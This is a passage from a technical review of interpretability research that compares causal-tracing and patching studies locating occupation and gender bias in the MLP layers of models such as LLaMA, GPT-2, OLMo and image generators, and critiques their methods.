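"Best fit" could mean that the ratings predict the indirect effects well in these regions, or that the slopes are large. The first doesn't imply the second, because very small effects can still follow the ratings closely. Limisiewicz and colleagues also describe these as the regions where gender bias is most prominent, so they probably mean both. They don't specify which token of the occupation word the first region concerns, although their position groups distinguish its first, middle and last tokens.

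They restored one layer at a time rather than a window of layers, so each measured effect belongs to a specific layer. Restoring a single layer probably has only a small effect, as it did when Meng and colleagues restored single MLPs for facts. The regression pools many prompts, which can reveal a weak but consistent effect.

As in GPT-J, the MLPs at the occupation word may be supplying the word's identity rather than its gender. In layer 0, attention at the occupation word can draw only on the embeddings of that word and of "The", so the MLP's output there depends almost entirely on which word it is. Later layers could compute the gender from this clean information. If so, definitional and stereotypical gender should return together, in roughly the same proportion as in the clean model, where the definitional slope is about 1.4 times the stereotypical one.

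The effect at the final token is harder to explain this way. By layer 18, many attention layers could have moved information from the occupation word to "because", and the MLPs there may turn it into a preference for a particular pronoun. If the late MLPs had a large effect because they are close to the output, the effect should keep growing up to the last layer, but it reverses there.

The two sites fit a version of Cai and colleagues' two-step account in which attention moves the information to "because" earlier, and the mid-upper MLPs there use it to raise "he". The trace doesn't show that the sites are connected this way. One could test this by restoring the lower MLPs at the occupation word while keeping the outputs of the mid-upper MLPs at the final token corrupted. If restoring the lower MLPs then had no effect, their effect would depend on the mid-upper ones. Limisiewicz and colleagues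 do not describe such a test.

### Why they chose the second site

Limisiewicz and colleagues wanted to find layers to edit, and they gave two reasons for choosing the mid-upper ones.

These layers appear to convey less signal about definitional gender than the lower layers do, which makes them attractive for an edit meant to remove stereotypes and keep definitional gender. The evidence is a plot of the slopes in the two regions. The paper describes the difference between them only as apparent, so this is weaker than a tested result.

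The second reason is that they expected information in the mid-upper layers to be more likely to generalise to professions the editing had not used. This is plausible. An MLP at the occupation word receives a representation of that word, and may respond quite differently to "lifeguard" and "plumber". By the end of the prompt, the representations of both may share something, such as "probably a man", and changing how an MLP responds to that would affect many professions at once. The trace doesn't test this expectation, though. A direct test would edit each site using one set of professions and compare the results on another, but all the edits they describe are in the mid-upper layers.

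Both reasons for choosing the second site concern which layers would be better to edit. Neither is that the second site has a larger effect on the pronoun, so we can't infer from the choice that the occupation word matters less.

The first reason also needs qualifying, because Limisiewicz and colleagues report on their poster that the weights for stereotypical and definitional gender are in the same layers, and they describe the mid-upper MLPs as responsible for both. This is consistent with the paper, since these layers can carry a lot of definitional gender but still less than the lower ones.

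In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz and colleagues searched the MLPs in layers 26 to 37 of Llama 2 13B for directions in their output (weighted combinations of its numbers) that vary with the stereotype. They also checked how strongly these directions vary with definitional gender. In layer 26, they found 724 directions. They kept the 12 most useful for definitional gender and removed the other 712, which eliminated 99.6 percent of the covariance with the stereotype but also 69.4 percent of the covariance with definitional gender. In the other layers, the loss for definitional gender ranged from 54.0 to 65.4 percent.

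So the two kinds of gender overlap considerably in the mid-upper layers, even with a method designed to separate them. In the published version, Limisiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that the two signals are probably correlated, and suggest that the model learned this from text in which the distinction is often vague. They did not measure the overlap in the lower layers, so we can't tell from their results whether it is worse there.

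They also found that definitional gender is concentrated in relatively few directions, while the stereotype is spread over many. Some of this difference may come from the words they used. They measured definitional gender with 26 words, such as "king" and "queen", and the stereotype with 219 professions, and a smaller set of words can vary in fewer ways. The measurement is also correlational, so a direction that varies with gender may not affect the pronoun. Restoration tests that effect directly.

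### The last layers and attention

The slopes are weakly negative in the last layers of LLaMA 7B. Restoring a clean MLP output there moves the gap slightly towards "she" for male-rated words and towards "he" for female-rated ones. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that these MLPs tend to counter the model's bias.

This must happen entirely or almost entirely at the final token, because the last layers have little or no attention above them to carry an effect from other positions. The last MLPs may moderate strong predictions. In the clean run, the state at "because" already favours "he", and the MLPs would slightly reduce that preference. Restoring only their output in the corrupted run would then bring back the reduction without the preference it normally offsets.

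If this is right, the last MLPs might do the same to any confident prediction, not just one involving gender. Tracing the same layers on prompts where the model strongly predicts another kind of word would help show whether the correction is general or specific to gender.

For the outputs of attention and of whole layers, the high effects are spread over more layers and token positions. Limisiewicz and colleagues conclude that these components primarily reflect bias from the MLPs. The spread is expected for whole layers because the running sum carries earlier contributions forward.

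The conclusion is less convincing for attention. We would also see a diffuse pattern if many attention layers each moved part of the gender information, or if some of it travelled through words in between, such as "laughed". In either case, attention would be necessary even though no single layer stood out. The pattern does suggest that attention has no site as localised as the MLP sites. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, by contrast, attention effects were concentrated in the top layers at the final token.

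### Larger models and later versions

Limisiewicz and colleagues also traced LLaMA 13B, 30B and 65B, and found similar patterns that shift with the number of layers. Across all sizes, they describe gender bias as most prominent in MLPs up to the 15th percentile of the layers and from the 65th to the 93rd. Converted into layers, this gives approximately:

| Model | Layers | Lower region | Mid-upper region |
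|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 32 | up to 5 | 21–30 |
| LLaMA 13B | 40 | up to 6 | 26–37 |
| LLaMA 30B | 60 | up to 9 | 39–56 |
| LLaMA 65B | 80 | up to 12 | 52–74 |

The lower region agrees with layers 0–5 in the 7B model, but the mid-upper region fits less well. The trace of LLaMA 7B gave layers 18–25, while the percentiles give about 21–30. The percentile range is close to layers 21–29, which Limisiewicz and colleagues chose to edit in the 7B model, and they recommend editing at the same percentiles. The range may therefore reflect their search for good editing settings as well as the traces. Layers 18–25 are the more direct report of where the traced effect is in LLaMA 7B.

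The pattern scales with depth across the four models, which makes it less likely to be an accident of one model. They aren't fully independent evidence, though, because they belong to one family and the experiments used the same prompts and ratings throughout.

*Dual Debiasing* contains no causal tracing of Llama 2 or Llama 3. Limisiewicz and colleagues take their choice of mid-upper MLPs from the earlier study and start editing about two thirds of the way up, at layer 26 in the 13B model and layer 21 in the smaller ones. The regression coefficients show that the later models behave much like the original LLaMA, but different layers could produce that behaviour. The analysis of directions in Llama 2 13B doesn't rule this out, since it covers only layers the researchers had already chosen.

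In *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models*, another group applied activation patching to two later Llama models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and to Mistral 7B, using templates built from a list of professions. They also used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of many patches from gradients instead of running each one. Their work is a better guide to the later models than the layer choices in *Dual Debiasing*. It points to the lower MLPs, which Limisiewicz and colleagues found in LLaMA but did not edit.

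## Gender tracing with stereotype sentences, medical conditions and image prompts

The occupation studies all give a model a word such as "nurse" and measure which pronoun it predicts. If lower-layer MLPs supply the gender of an occupation, they might do something similar for other cue words, such as the name of a disease that is more common in women. Several groups have traced gender with other prompts and interventions, so we can check whether they also found an effect in the MLPs at the cue word.

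Only two of these studies test occupations substantially, and none traces an occupation word to a pronoun. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, located gender at the names of medical conditions and then tried the same intervention on sentences about professions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, kept the occupation in an image prompt constant and changed the gender stated next to it. The other studies mainly use gender words such as "girls", personas such as "good student", or styles of phrasing.

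### From a gender word to a trait

In *BiasEdit*, Xu and colleagues traced the 24-layer GPT-2 medium on 500 sentences from StereoSet. Each sentence has a blank that either a stereotyped or an anti-stereotyped word can fill. In "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the stereotyped word is "soft" and the anti-stereotyped word is "determined".

The StereoSet sentence reverses the direction of an occupation prompt. After "The nurse is crying because", the model has to predict a gender from an occupation. In the StereoSet sentence, "girls" already specifies the gender, and the model has to predict a trait from it. The two tasks may well use different associations. If lower-layer MLPs also matter at "girls", they can't be inferring a gender from a stereotype, since the word already has one.

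Xu and colleagues added noise to the gender words only, and measured the gap between the two versions of the sentence as they restored one state at a time:

$$b = \left|\log P(\text{stereotyped version}) - \log P(\text{anti-stereotyped version})\right|$$

The log-probability of each version is an average over all its tokens. A larger $b$ counts as more bias.

At the gender word, restoring MLP outputs in layers 0–5 recovered much more of the gap than restoring attention outputs. The MLP effect peaked at layer 5, while the attention effect varied little between layers. This MLP site spans relative depths from 0 to about 0.21, close to the lower site in LLaMA 7B. So an early MLP site reappears at the cue word when the cue is a gender word and the output is a trait.

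The token just before the trait ("more" in the example) also had a large effect, in the upper layers. The model predicts the trait from this position, so it corresponds to the final token of an occupation prompt. However, this result comes from restoring whole hidden states, which always has a large effect there. It is therefore not good evidence for a second MLP site like the one in LLaMA. Xu and colleagues say in the main text that MLPs in both bottom and upper blocks substantially influence bias, but the averages they discuss in the appendix support this more clearly for the bottom blocks.

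### How much of the gap comes from gender

The words that $b$ compares, such as "soft" and "determined", differ in how common they are and how well they fit the sentence, so the gap between them would not be zero even in a model with no gender associations. The pronoun gap has this weakness to a lesser degree. Its two pronouns are the same in every prompt, so a regression can remove the general lean towards "he". This correction doesn't work for $b$, because the pair of words in StereoSet changes with each sentence.

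Suppose the log-probability of "soft" is 1.2 higher than that of "determined" after "Girls tend to be more", and 0.9 higher after "Boys tend to be more" (these numbers are invented). The gap for the first sentence is 1.2, but only 0.3 of it depends on gender. Restoring an MLP output at "girls" could widen the gap just by making the sentence look like ordinary English again.

One could remove the part that has nothing to do with gender by tracing both versions and subtracting:

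$$d = \left[\ell(\text{soft}\mid\text{girls}) - \ell(\text{determined}\mid\text{girls})\right] - \left[\ell(\text{soft}\mid\text{boys}) - \ell(\text{determined}\mid\text{boys})\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-probability of the trait after the start of the sentence. If "soft" is the more common word, its frequency adds the same amount to both brackets and cancels out. Xu and colleagues built a set of gender-swapped sentences, but they used it to test their edits. Tracing those sentences as well would show how much of the effect in layers 0–5 is due to gender.

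### The same early layers for race and personas

Xu and colleagues ran the same trace on words for race. MLPs again mattered more than attention in the lower layers, this time in layers 0–10.

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a study that doesn't involve gender or occupations. Poonia and Jain instructed Llama 3.2 1B to answer multiple-choice exam questions as a particular kind of student, such as an "Asian student" or a "good student". They chose "student" because it has no gender. Any two personas differ by only one token, so they could patch activations from one persona's run into the other's without adding noise. They used questions that the model answered correctly with the first persona and incorrectly with the second, and measured how far each patch moved the model back towards the correct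 answer.

Patching had the most consistent effect for MLPs in layers 1–3 and for attention in layers 9–11, out of 16 layers. Poonia and Jain found that patching the first MLP layer at the persona token alone had almost as large an effect as patching it at every position. They suggest that early MLPs turn the persona word into a richer representation, which attention in the middle layers then uses. This resembles the two-step account that Cai and colleagues proposed for gender.

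Poonia and Jain also have some evidence that the two steps are connected. Certain attention heads attended strongly to the persona token when it named a race or a colour. Replacing the early MLP outputs with those for a persona such as "good student" made these heads attend to the token much less. For most heads, only the first MLP layer had a sizeable effect.

Personas had little effect on the answers overall. For example, the probability of the correct answer averaged only 0.0027 lower for negative personas than for positive ones. The questions where the persona changed the answer are a selected group, like the most biased sentences in Cai and colleagues' work, so what happens in them may not be typical.

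Still, these results make it less likely that the lower site is specific to gender. If early MLPs matter at "girls", at words for race and at "good", they probably do something general, such as representing the word's meaning, that later layers need for many different predictions. A direct test would trace the same occupation word with two different outputs. If the MLPs that restore "she" after "The nurse is crying because" also restore "hospital" after "The nurse works in a", they probably supply the meaning of "nurse" as a whole.

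### Inserting "male" at the name of a disease

Ahsan and colleagues also found a site at the cue word, but in a much higher layer. They studied OLMo-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with 32 layers, and asked it to write short descriptions of invented patients. They used ten prompts and generated 1,000 descriptions for each medical condition. The patient was female in 98 percent of the descriptions for sarcoidosis and 94 percent of those for multiple sclerosis. In US studies, women make up about 64 percent of people with sarcoidosis and 76 percent of people with multiple sclerosis.

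To find where the model represents the patient's gender, they used counterfactual patching:

1. They ran the model on "The patient is Male" and stored the MLP output at "Male" in every layer.

2. They ran it on a request for a patient description, and at one position and layer they replaced the MLP output with the stored one from the same layer.

3. They measured how far the probability of "Male" rose, as a share of the most it could have risen.

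The measure in the third step is the *rewrite score*:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_*(\text{Male}) - p(\text{Male})}{1 - p(\text{Male})}$$

Here $p$ is the probability before patching and $p_*$ the probability after it. If patching raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.24, for example, the score is 0.19/0.95, or 0.2.

The score, averaged over six conditions for which the model produces mostly women, was highest at layer 18, at the last token of the condition's name. An earlier token in the name worked better for rheumatoid arthritis and sarcoidosis. Ahsan and colleagues suggest that the model may already identify the condition at that point, for example at "rheumatoid". The same could happen with occupations of several tokens, so the last token may not always be the best place to look.

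The table compares this result with the other MLP sites at a cue word:

| Cue word | Model | MLP layers with the clearest effect | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | LLaMA 7B | 0–5 | 0–0.16 |
| Gender word | GPT-2 medium | 0–5 | 0–0.21 |
| Race word | GPT-2 medium | 0–10 | 0–0.42 |
| Persona | Llama 3.2 1B | 1–3 | 0.06–0.19 |
| Medical condition | OLMo-7B-Instruct | 18 | 0.56 |

The second site in LLaMA 7B also begins at layer 18, and that model has 32 layers as well. But the LLaMA site is at the final token, while the OLMo site is at the cue word, so the matching layer numbers don't mean that the two studies found the same thing.

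The difference in depth may arise because the experiments measure different things. Causal tracing restores a value that the model computed for "nurse", so it can show where the model's own processing of "nurse" matters. Ahsan and colleagues inserted a value that the model had computed for "Male". Their map shows where a gender signal from another sentence can enter and still affect the output, which is not necessarily where the model produces its own association between multiple sclerosis and women.

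An early layer could easily score low on such a map even if it matters in normal use. Suppose we insert the layer 2 output for "Male" at "sclerosis". The embedding of "sclerosis" is still there, and many MLPs above layer 2 will still process that position as part of a disease name. They may override the inserted signal or fail to respond to it. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same method found an early site for race at layer 4, as well as one at layers 18–20.

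The study also doesn't show whether MLPs matter more than attention, because Ahsan and colleagues patched only MLP outputs when they searched for gender. They chose MLPs because earlier work had found that MLPs enrich the representation of words.

### What scaling changes

For multiple sclerosis and sarcoidosis, inserting the "Male" output at layer 18 was not enough to change the patient's gender in the generated descriptions. It worked only when Ahsan and colleagues multiplied the output by a factor $c$. With $c = 2$ or more, every patient became male. At the last token of the condition's name, the hidden state after the patch is

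$$h^{(18)} = h^{(17)} + a^{(18)} + c \cdot m^{(18)}_{\text{Male}}$$

The first term, $h^{(17)}$, contains everything the lower layers have added about the disease, including any association with women. The patch may fail at $c = 1$ because this earlier information outweighs the inserted output. This would be consistent with the lower layers having already supplied much of the gender information by layer 18. Information that attention has already moved to other positions could also contribute, since the patch doesn't change those positions.

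Scaling the inserted value limits what we can conclude from a success. With $c = 1$, we insert a value that the MLP produces in a different sentence. With $c = 2$, the value is twice as large, and the MLP may never produce anything like it. A success then shows that later layers respond to this direction when the signal is strong enough, but not that layer 18 normally determines the patient's gender.

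The rewrite scores don't settle this either. A peak at layer 18 means that patching had a larger effect there than at other layers, but the effect could still be small.

The text remained fluent after patching. Ahsan and colleagues measured its perplexity with a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found little change. The scaled patch therefore does not simply break the model, but this result doesn't show that the model ordinarily works the way the patch suggests. Inserting the same scaled output at other layers would be a useful test. If a factor of 5 changed the gender at almost any middle layer, there would be less reason to single out layer 18.

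In one case, patching worked well without scaling. Before patching, the model made only 8 percent of colon cancer patients female. Ahsan and colleagues took the layer 18 output from a prompt about preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, and inserted it at "colon cancer" with $c = 1$, which raised the share of women to 96 percent. This is stronger evidence about layer 18 than the scaled results, because an output of ordinary size was enough to change the patients' gender.

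It is not clear why patching towards "female" was easier. The model may be biased towards female patients in general, since it produces mostly women even for asthma, bronchitis and high blood pressure. Patching towards "male" would then have to overcome that bias. The preeclampsia output may also contain information about pregnancy, not just gender. Patching from "preeclampsia" and from "prostate cancer" into a condition for which the model produces men and women equally often would help to separate these explanations.

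### The same patch on professions

Ahsan and colleagues also took the layer 18 output at "prostate" from a prompt about prostate cancer, and found that scaling it up and patching it in made the model describe patients as male. They then tested it on occupations, combining 17 templates from Vig and colleagues with 28 professions labeled female in the same work. Of the 476 resulting prompts, 46 led the model to write a female pronoun. They used 20 of these to choose a scaling factor of 5, then patched the other 26. The gender changed in 25 of them, and in the remaining one when they raised the factor to 7. For example, "The nurse was fired because she" became "The nurse was fired because he".

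The model can respond to a gender signal from a medical prompt when writing about a nurse or a secretary. This suggests that later layers use a similar representation of gender in both settings.

But the experiment does not show which layer holds the gender association for an occupation, because Ahsan and colleagues had already chosen layer 18 from the medical prompts and did not compare it with lower layers. The factor of 5 is also larger than the medical prompts needed. One could test whether the MLP at layer 18 normally carries the stereotype about nurses by replacing its output at "nurse" with the average output across many professions and checking whether the probability of "she" falls.

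### Patching whole layers

Other studies patch a layer's complete output, so they can't show whether MLPs or attention produce an effect. The choice of token positions can also largely determine which layers look important.

Xu and colleagues cite *Large Language Model Bias Mitigation from the Perspective of Knowledge Editing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that bias is localised. Chen, Li and colleagues used a form of causal tracing to choose a layer for an added debiasing network. They studied biases about gender, race and religion, mainly in BERT and GPT-2. *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), by the same group, explains the procedure in more detail. They run the model on a prompt about one social group, such as "Mom is more likely to", and store the hidden states. They then change "Mom" to "Dad" and restore the stored states one layer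 at a time. The layer that recovers most of the original probability of "take care of the child" is the "decisive layer". Their illustration uses nurses and doctors, but their definition of a bias covers any social group.

In the main text of their 2024 study on knowledge editing, Chen, Li and colleagues do not say which layer was decisive. The layer number would also be hard to interpret without knowing which positions they restored. If they restored only the hidden state at "Mom", the earliest layers should recover nearly the full effect, as in any hidden-state trace at the cue word. If they restored every position, each layer should recover the full effect, and no layer would stand out. Either result would follow from how transformers work, whatever the model has learned about mothers. They then add their network to the MLP of the chosen layer, but tracing hidden states gives no particular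 reason to choose the MLP over attention.

A similar problem affects *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026), a more recent study of how people phrase their requests. It examined features that linguists have found to be more common in women's writing, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and words like "we" and "our". GPT-4 rewrote real requests for emails and job applications in two versions, one with these features and one without. Models gave plainer and less formal responses to the version with them. The cue is spread over the whole prompt, and the experiment involves neither an occupation word nor a pronoun as the output.

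To find the layers responsible, Van Koevering and Field ran 1,034 pairs of prompts through Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers. They replaced one layer's activations for the women-associated version with those for the men-associated version, and measured the change in the model's output distribution using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The KL divergence was about 6.4 to 6.6 in layers 0–7, 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22. They conclude that the early layers contribute the most.

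But patching a whole early layer is almost the same as swapping the prompt. If we replace the hidden states at every position after layer 3, the later layers compute what they would have computed for the other prompt, and the model produces that prompt's output. The same holds at layer 15 or layer 22, so with complete replacement the divergence should be the same in every layer.

The measured values do fall with depth, which suggests that the replacement was incomplete. This could easily happen because the two versions often differ in length. For example, "Compose an email to schedule" becomes "Let's compose an email together to arrange". Some positions then have no counterpart and may keep their original values. The later the patched layer, the fewer layers remain in which attention can carry the new information to those positions, so the output changes less. This would produce a gradual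 decline regardless of which layers process the phrasing.

Reporting the divergence between the two unpatched outputs would also help. If it is also about 6.5, patching the early layers does no more than swap the prompts. If it is much lower, the patches are disrupting the model in some other way, perhaps by putting activations at the wrong positions.

Van Koevering and Field also trained simple classifiers on the activations. At layer 5, the classifiers could tell the two styles of phrasing apart with 98.8 percent accuracy. They could also tell, with 71.7 percent accuracy, whether a prompt asked the model to sign off with a man's or a woman's name. In a separate experiment with GPT-4, however, the name had almost no effect on the responses. If the same is true of Llama, early layers can contain information about gender that makes almost no difference to the output.

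### Occupations in image prompts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues traced two image generators, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. Both are transformers that turn random noise into an image over a series of steps. In each step, all the layers process tokens for the prompt together with tokens for parts of the image, and attention can move information between the two in both directions.

For each test, they wrote two prompts with the same occupation and a different gender or race. One might ask for a male doctor and the other for a female doctor. They generated an image from each, starting from the same noise. They then repeated the first run and replaced one layer's output at the image tokens with the output from the second run, during roughly the first 30 percent of the process. The score for a layer is high if the resulting image looks like the second one:

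$$C(l) = 1 - \text{LPIPS}(\text{patched image}, \text{second image})$$

LPIPS is a measure of how different two images look to people.

In FLUX.1-dev, which has 57 layers, the score peaked at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54. In Stable Diffusion 3, which has 24 layers, the peaks were less distinct, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues took the six layers with the highest scores (0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22). Both models have influential layers near the bottom and top, but FLUX.1-dev also has two in between.

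Both prompts contain the same occupation, and each specifies a gender, so the trace shows which layers turn a stated gender or race into an image. It does not follow an association between occupation and gender. Different layers could make the model draw a man when the prompt includes "doctor" but no gender.

It also can't confirm or rule out an MLP site at the cue word, since Chen, Zhang and colleagues patched whole layers and only at image tokens. Their only suggestion about MLPs is a hypothesis about FLUX.1-dev. Attention between tokens was weak at layer 26, and they propose that MLPs in the following layers process the gender information.

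The score also reflects changes other than gender. Changing "male" to "female" may alter the clothes, the pose and the background, so a layer that determines the layout of the image could score highly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe the earliest influential layers as setting the coarse structure. They used a face classifier to measure gender when they evaluated their debiasing method, and applying that classifier to the patched images would trace gender itself.

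In a separate experiment that measures stereotyping more directly, Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 3's internal text features for prompts that named only an occupation with those for prompts that added a stereotypical or anti-stereotypical gender or race. The neutral features soon became more similar to the stereotypical ones. The researchers think the emerging image feeds the stereotype back into the text features. When they steered only the image tokens, the text features moved away from the stereotypical ones, so the image can influence the text. But the comparison doesn't rule out that the text encoder represented "doctor" as more similar to "male doctor" from the start.

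They also tested whether intervening at the traced layers works better than intervening at other layers. Their debiasing method adds a learned vector to the image tokens at the chosen layers. They scored the results from 0, if every image shows the same gender, to 1, if men and women are equally common. On Stable Diffusion 3, the score for gender was 0.113 without intervention and 0.597 with vectors at the six traced layers. Randomly chosen layers raised it to 0.430, about two thirds of the improvement from the traced layers, so much of the model's control over gender seems to be available from other layers too.

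## Why the studies name different layers

Cai and colleagues attribute occupation gender mainly to "bottom" MLPs and Limisiewicz and colleagues to "mid-upper" ones, while Ahsan and colleagues place patient gender in "middle" ones. The three groups also differ in what they damaged, restored and measured, and in which token they describe, so their labels may not conflict.

The table lists these settings for each MLP trace. Cai and colleagues traced GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, Limisiewicz and colleagues traced LLaMA 7B, *BiasEdit* covers GPT-2 medium, and Ahsan and colleagues patched OLMo-7B-Instruct.

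| Model | Layers | Corruption | Restored or inserted | Output measure | Token position | MLP layers with the clearest effect | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | Noise on every token | Ten MLP outputs | Absolute pronoun gap | Last occupation token | "Bottom" | No figure |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | Noise on every token | Ten MLP outputs | Absolute pronoun gap | Probably the final token | Around 35 | 0.73 |
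| GPT-J | 28 | Noise on every token | Ten MLP outputs | Absolute pronoun gap | Last occupation token | "Bottom" (3–8 when edited) | 0.11–0.29 |
| LLaMA 7B | 32 | Noise on the occupation | One MLP output | Regression on the signed pronoun gap | Occupation word | 0–5 | 0–0.16 |
| LLaMA 7B | 32 | Noise on the occupation | One MLP output | Regression on the signed pronoun gap | Final token | 18–25 | 0.56–0.78 |
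| GPT-2 medium | 24 | Noise on the gender word | One MLP output | Absolute gap in log-probability | Gender word | 0–5, peak at 5 | 0–0.21 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 32 | None | One MLP output from "Male" | Rise in the probability of "Male" | Last token of the condition | 18 | 0.56 |

Numbering layers from 0 instead of 1 changes relative depth by at most 0.04 in these models, the largest change being in GPT-2 medium, the shallowest. A larger risk is that early MLPs might do a job that takes the same number of layers in every model, which would make dividing by the total number of layers misleading. The LLaMA family provides some evidence for using relative depth, since its traced patterns shifted with the layer count as the models grew from 32 to 80 layers.

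### Comparing the same token position

The results conflict much less when we compare effects at the same position. At the word that carries the cue, all the noise-based traces show the clearest MLP effect near the bottom of the model. At the end of the prompt, LLaMA 7B has an MLP site at a relative depth of 0.56 to 0.78. If the late MLP effect in GPT-2 XL is at the final token, as is likely, it falls within this range. Both models would then have both sites, and the two groups of researchers would have emphasised different ones.

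Three differences remain. Cai and colleagues mention no late MLP effect in GPT-J. They found its attention effects concentrated in the top layers at the final token, whereas LLaMA's were spread out. In OLMo, the MLP effect at the cue word is in the middle layers.

The agreement at the cue word also needs checking, because any GPT-2 trace could show an effect in the lowest layers even if those layers had no special role in gender. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP in GPT-2 has a large influence on the output regardless of the task, so they disregard the high values in the first three layers of their own plots.

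Cai and colleagues' result for GPT-2 XL is the most vulnerable to this problem. A ten-layer window centred at layer 4 or below includes layer 0, so the first MLP alone could produce a peak there, and they don't report where their bottom peak is. Their test with the MLPs held at corrupted values is some evidence against this explanation. A hidden state after layer 1 already contains the first MLP's output. If that output were enough, restoring the state would bring back the pronoun gap even with the later MLPs corrupted. But the effect of the bottom states fell sharply, so later MLPs at the same position must contribute too.

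The first MLP's dominance is less of a concern for the trace in *BiasEdit*, because that trace restores single layers and peaks at layer 5 rather than layer 0. For LLaMA, Limisiewicz and colleagues report layers 0–5 as one region, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from layer 0. Zhang and Nanda's remark concerns GPT-2, and the first MLP in LLaMA may not be as dominant.

### Which words receive the noise

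Corrupting different tokens can change the result even when the model and task stay the same. Zhang and Nanda showed this in GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three attention heads, called name movers, that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", activation patching missed at least two of the three. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, most combinations of corruption method and output measure found all three. They suggest that patching traces different information when different tokens are corrupted.

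Cai and colleagues added noise to every token, while Limisiewicz and colleagues added it only to the occupation, which affects how their results compare. In "The nurse is crying because", attention at "because" uses the hidden state there to determine which earlier words to read. Noise on every token damages that state too, so attention may read the wrong words as well as damaged content from "nurse". Restoring the attention output repairs both problems, which could make attention at the final token look more important in Cai and colleagues' traces than in Limisiewicz and colleagues' traces of LLaMA.

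It doesn't explain why GPT-J has no reported late MLP effect. The late MLPs at "because" receive the same damaged information, so their clean outputs should also have more to repair.

Adding noise to every token also made it harder for Cai and colleagues to find an effect at the occupation word. When they restored the MLP outputs at "nurse", the information still had to reach the end of the prompt through attention that the noise had disrupted. They found a strong effect there anyway, which counts in favour of the lower site.

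### Adding noise or replacing the word

All the noise-based gender traces used roughly the same strength of noise, so noise strength can't explain why their results differ. But it could have distorted all of them in the same way.

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement, a form of counterfactual patching that swaps a key word for a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". They built 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL and restored MLP outputs at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

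Zhang and Nanda think that noise causes this partly by putting the model in a state it never encountered in training. In the "John and Mary" task, the name movers normally give "Mary" 58 percent of their attention. With noise on the second "John", the name movers gave "Mary" 26 percent and "John" 21 percent. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally guide the name movers. This fully recovered the model's preference for the right name when they had replaced the word, but only about half when they had added noise. So noise can damage the mechanism that a restored value depends on, which may make a component look less important than it is.

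Noise doesn't always produce taller peaks, though. In GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda found that replacement gave peaks up to four times as sharp for addition and subtraction, while the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication. They explicitly decline to call results from noise illusory. Their experiments covered models of up to 6 billion parameters and did not include gender, so the factor of two to five can't be applied to occupation prompts.

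Vig and colleagues found neuron effects in early layers by replacing "nurse" with "man" rather than by adding noise, so their result gives some support to the lower site. It is stronger evidence for an early location than for MLPs in particular.

Replacement would suit occupation prompts well. If the experimenter replaces "nurse" with "mechanic", the corrupted prompt still refers to a person, so restoring a state that encodes only that the subject is a person would have little effect. This would address a weakness in both occupation studies, where part of the recovered gap may come from restoring that information. The main practical difficulty is that the two occupations must have the same number of tokens.

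Later work largely agrees with Zhang and Nanda's advice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of methods for finding the components behind a behaviour, says that the choice of corruption matters. It considers activations from other examples of the same task more realistic than noise, but notes that using them requires suitable pairs of prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general theory of deep learning, adds that a clean value may be incompatible with the corrupted context around it. It recommends combining patching with removing components, testing on new kinds of prompts, and running controls that patch unrelated states.

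### Restoring one layer or ten

On factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda found that windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as those from summing single-layer effects. The peak at layer 15 was weak when they plotted the single-layer effects without summing them.

They propose two reasons why restoring the layers in a window together has a larger effect. Joint restoration may stop corrupted information from passing through those layers, or the layers may together perform some computation that none of them can do alone. In the second case, the larger effect is real but comes from the layers as a group.

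This criticism applies to Cai and colleagues, whose ten-layer windows could have enlarged and blurred the peaks in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. But windows can't explain why a lower site appears at all, since the single-layer traces of LLaMA 7B and GPT-2 medium also show one. If Cai and colleagues shortened their windows at the edge of the model, as Meng and colleagues did, a window centred on layer 0 would restore only six layers, which would make a peak at the very bottom smaller. Zhang and Nanda also accept windows when single layers seem to have small effects, which is why Cai and colleagues say they used them.

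Windows don't explain the missing late site in GPT-J either. Scaled to GPT-J's 28 layers, the late LLaMA site would fall at about layers 16 to 22. A window centred on layer 18 would restore all of these layers together, so it should make such a site easier to see. Windows centred a few layers higher would also include the last MLPs, which slightly counteract the stereotype in LLaMA. That could lower the measured effect and shift its peak to earlier layers, but it probably wouldn't hide the site completely.

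### What the absolute gap hides

Cai and colleagues measure $|P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she})|$. This doesn't show which pronoun the model prefers, so it can mislead. In an invented example, the model prefers "she" after a sentence about a nurse in the clean run. Noise reverses the preference, and restoring one site undoes half of the change.

| Run | P(she) | P(he) | Absolute gap | Signed gap, P(she) − P(he) |
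|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Corrupted | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| One site restored | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

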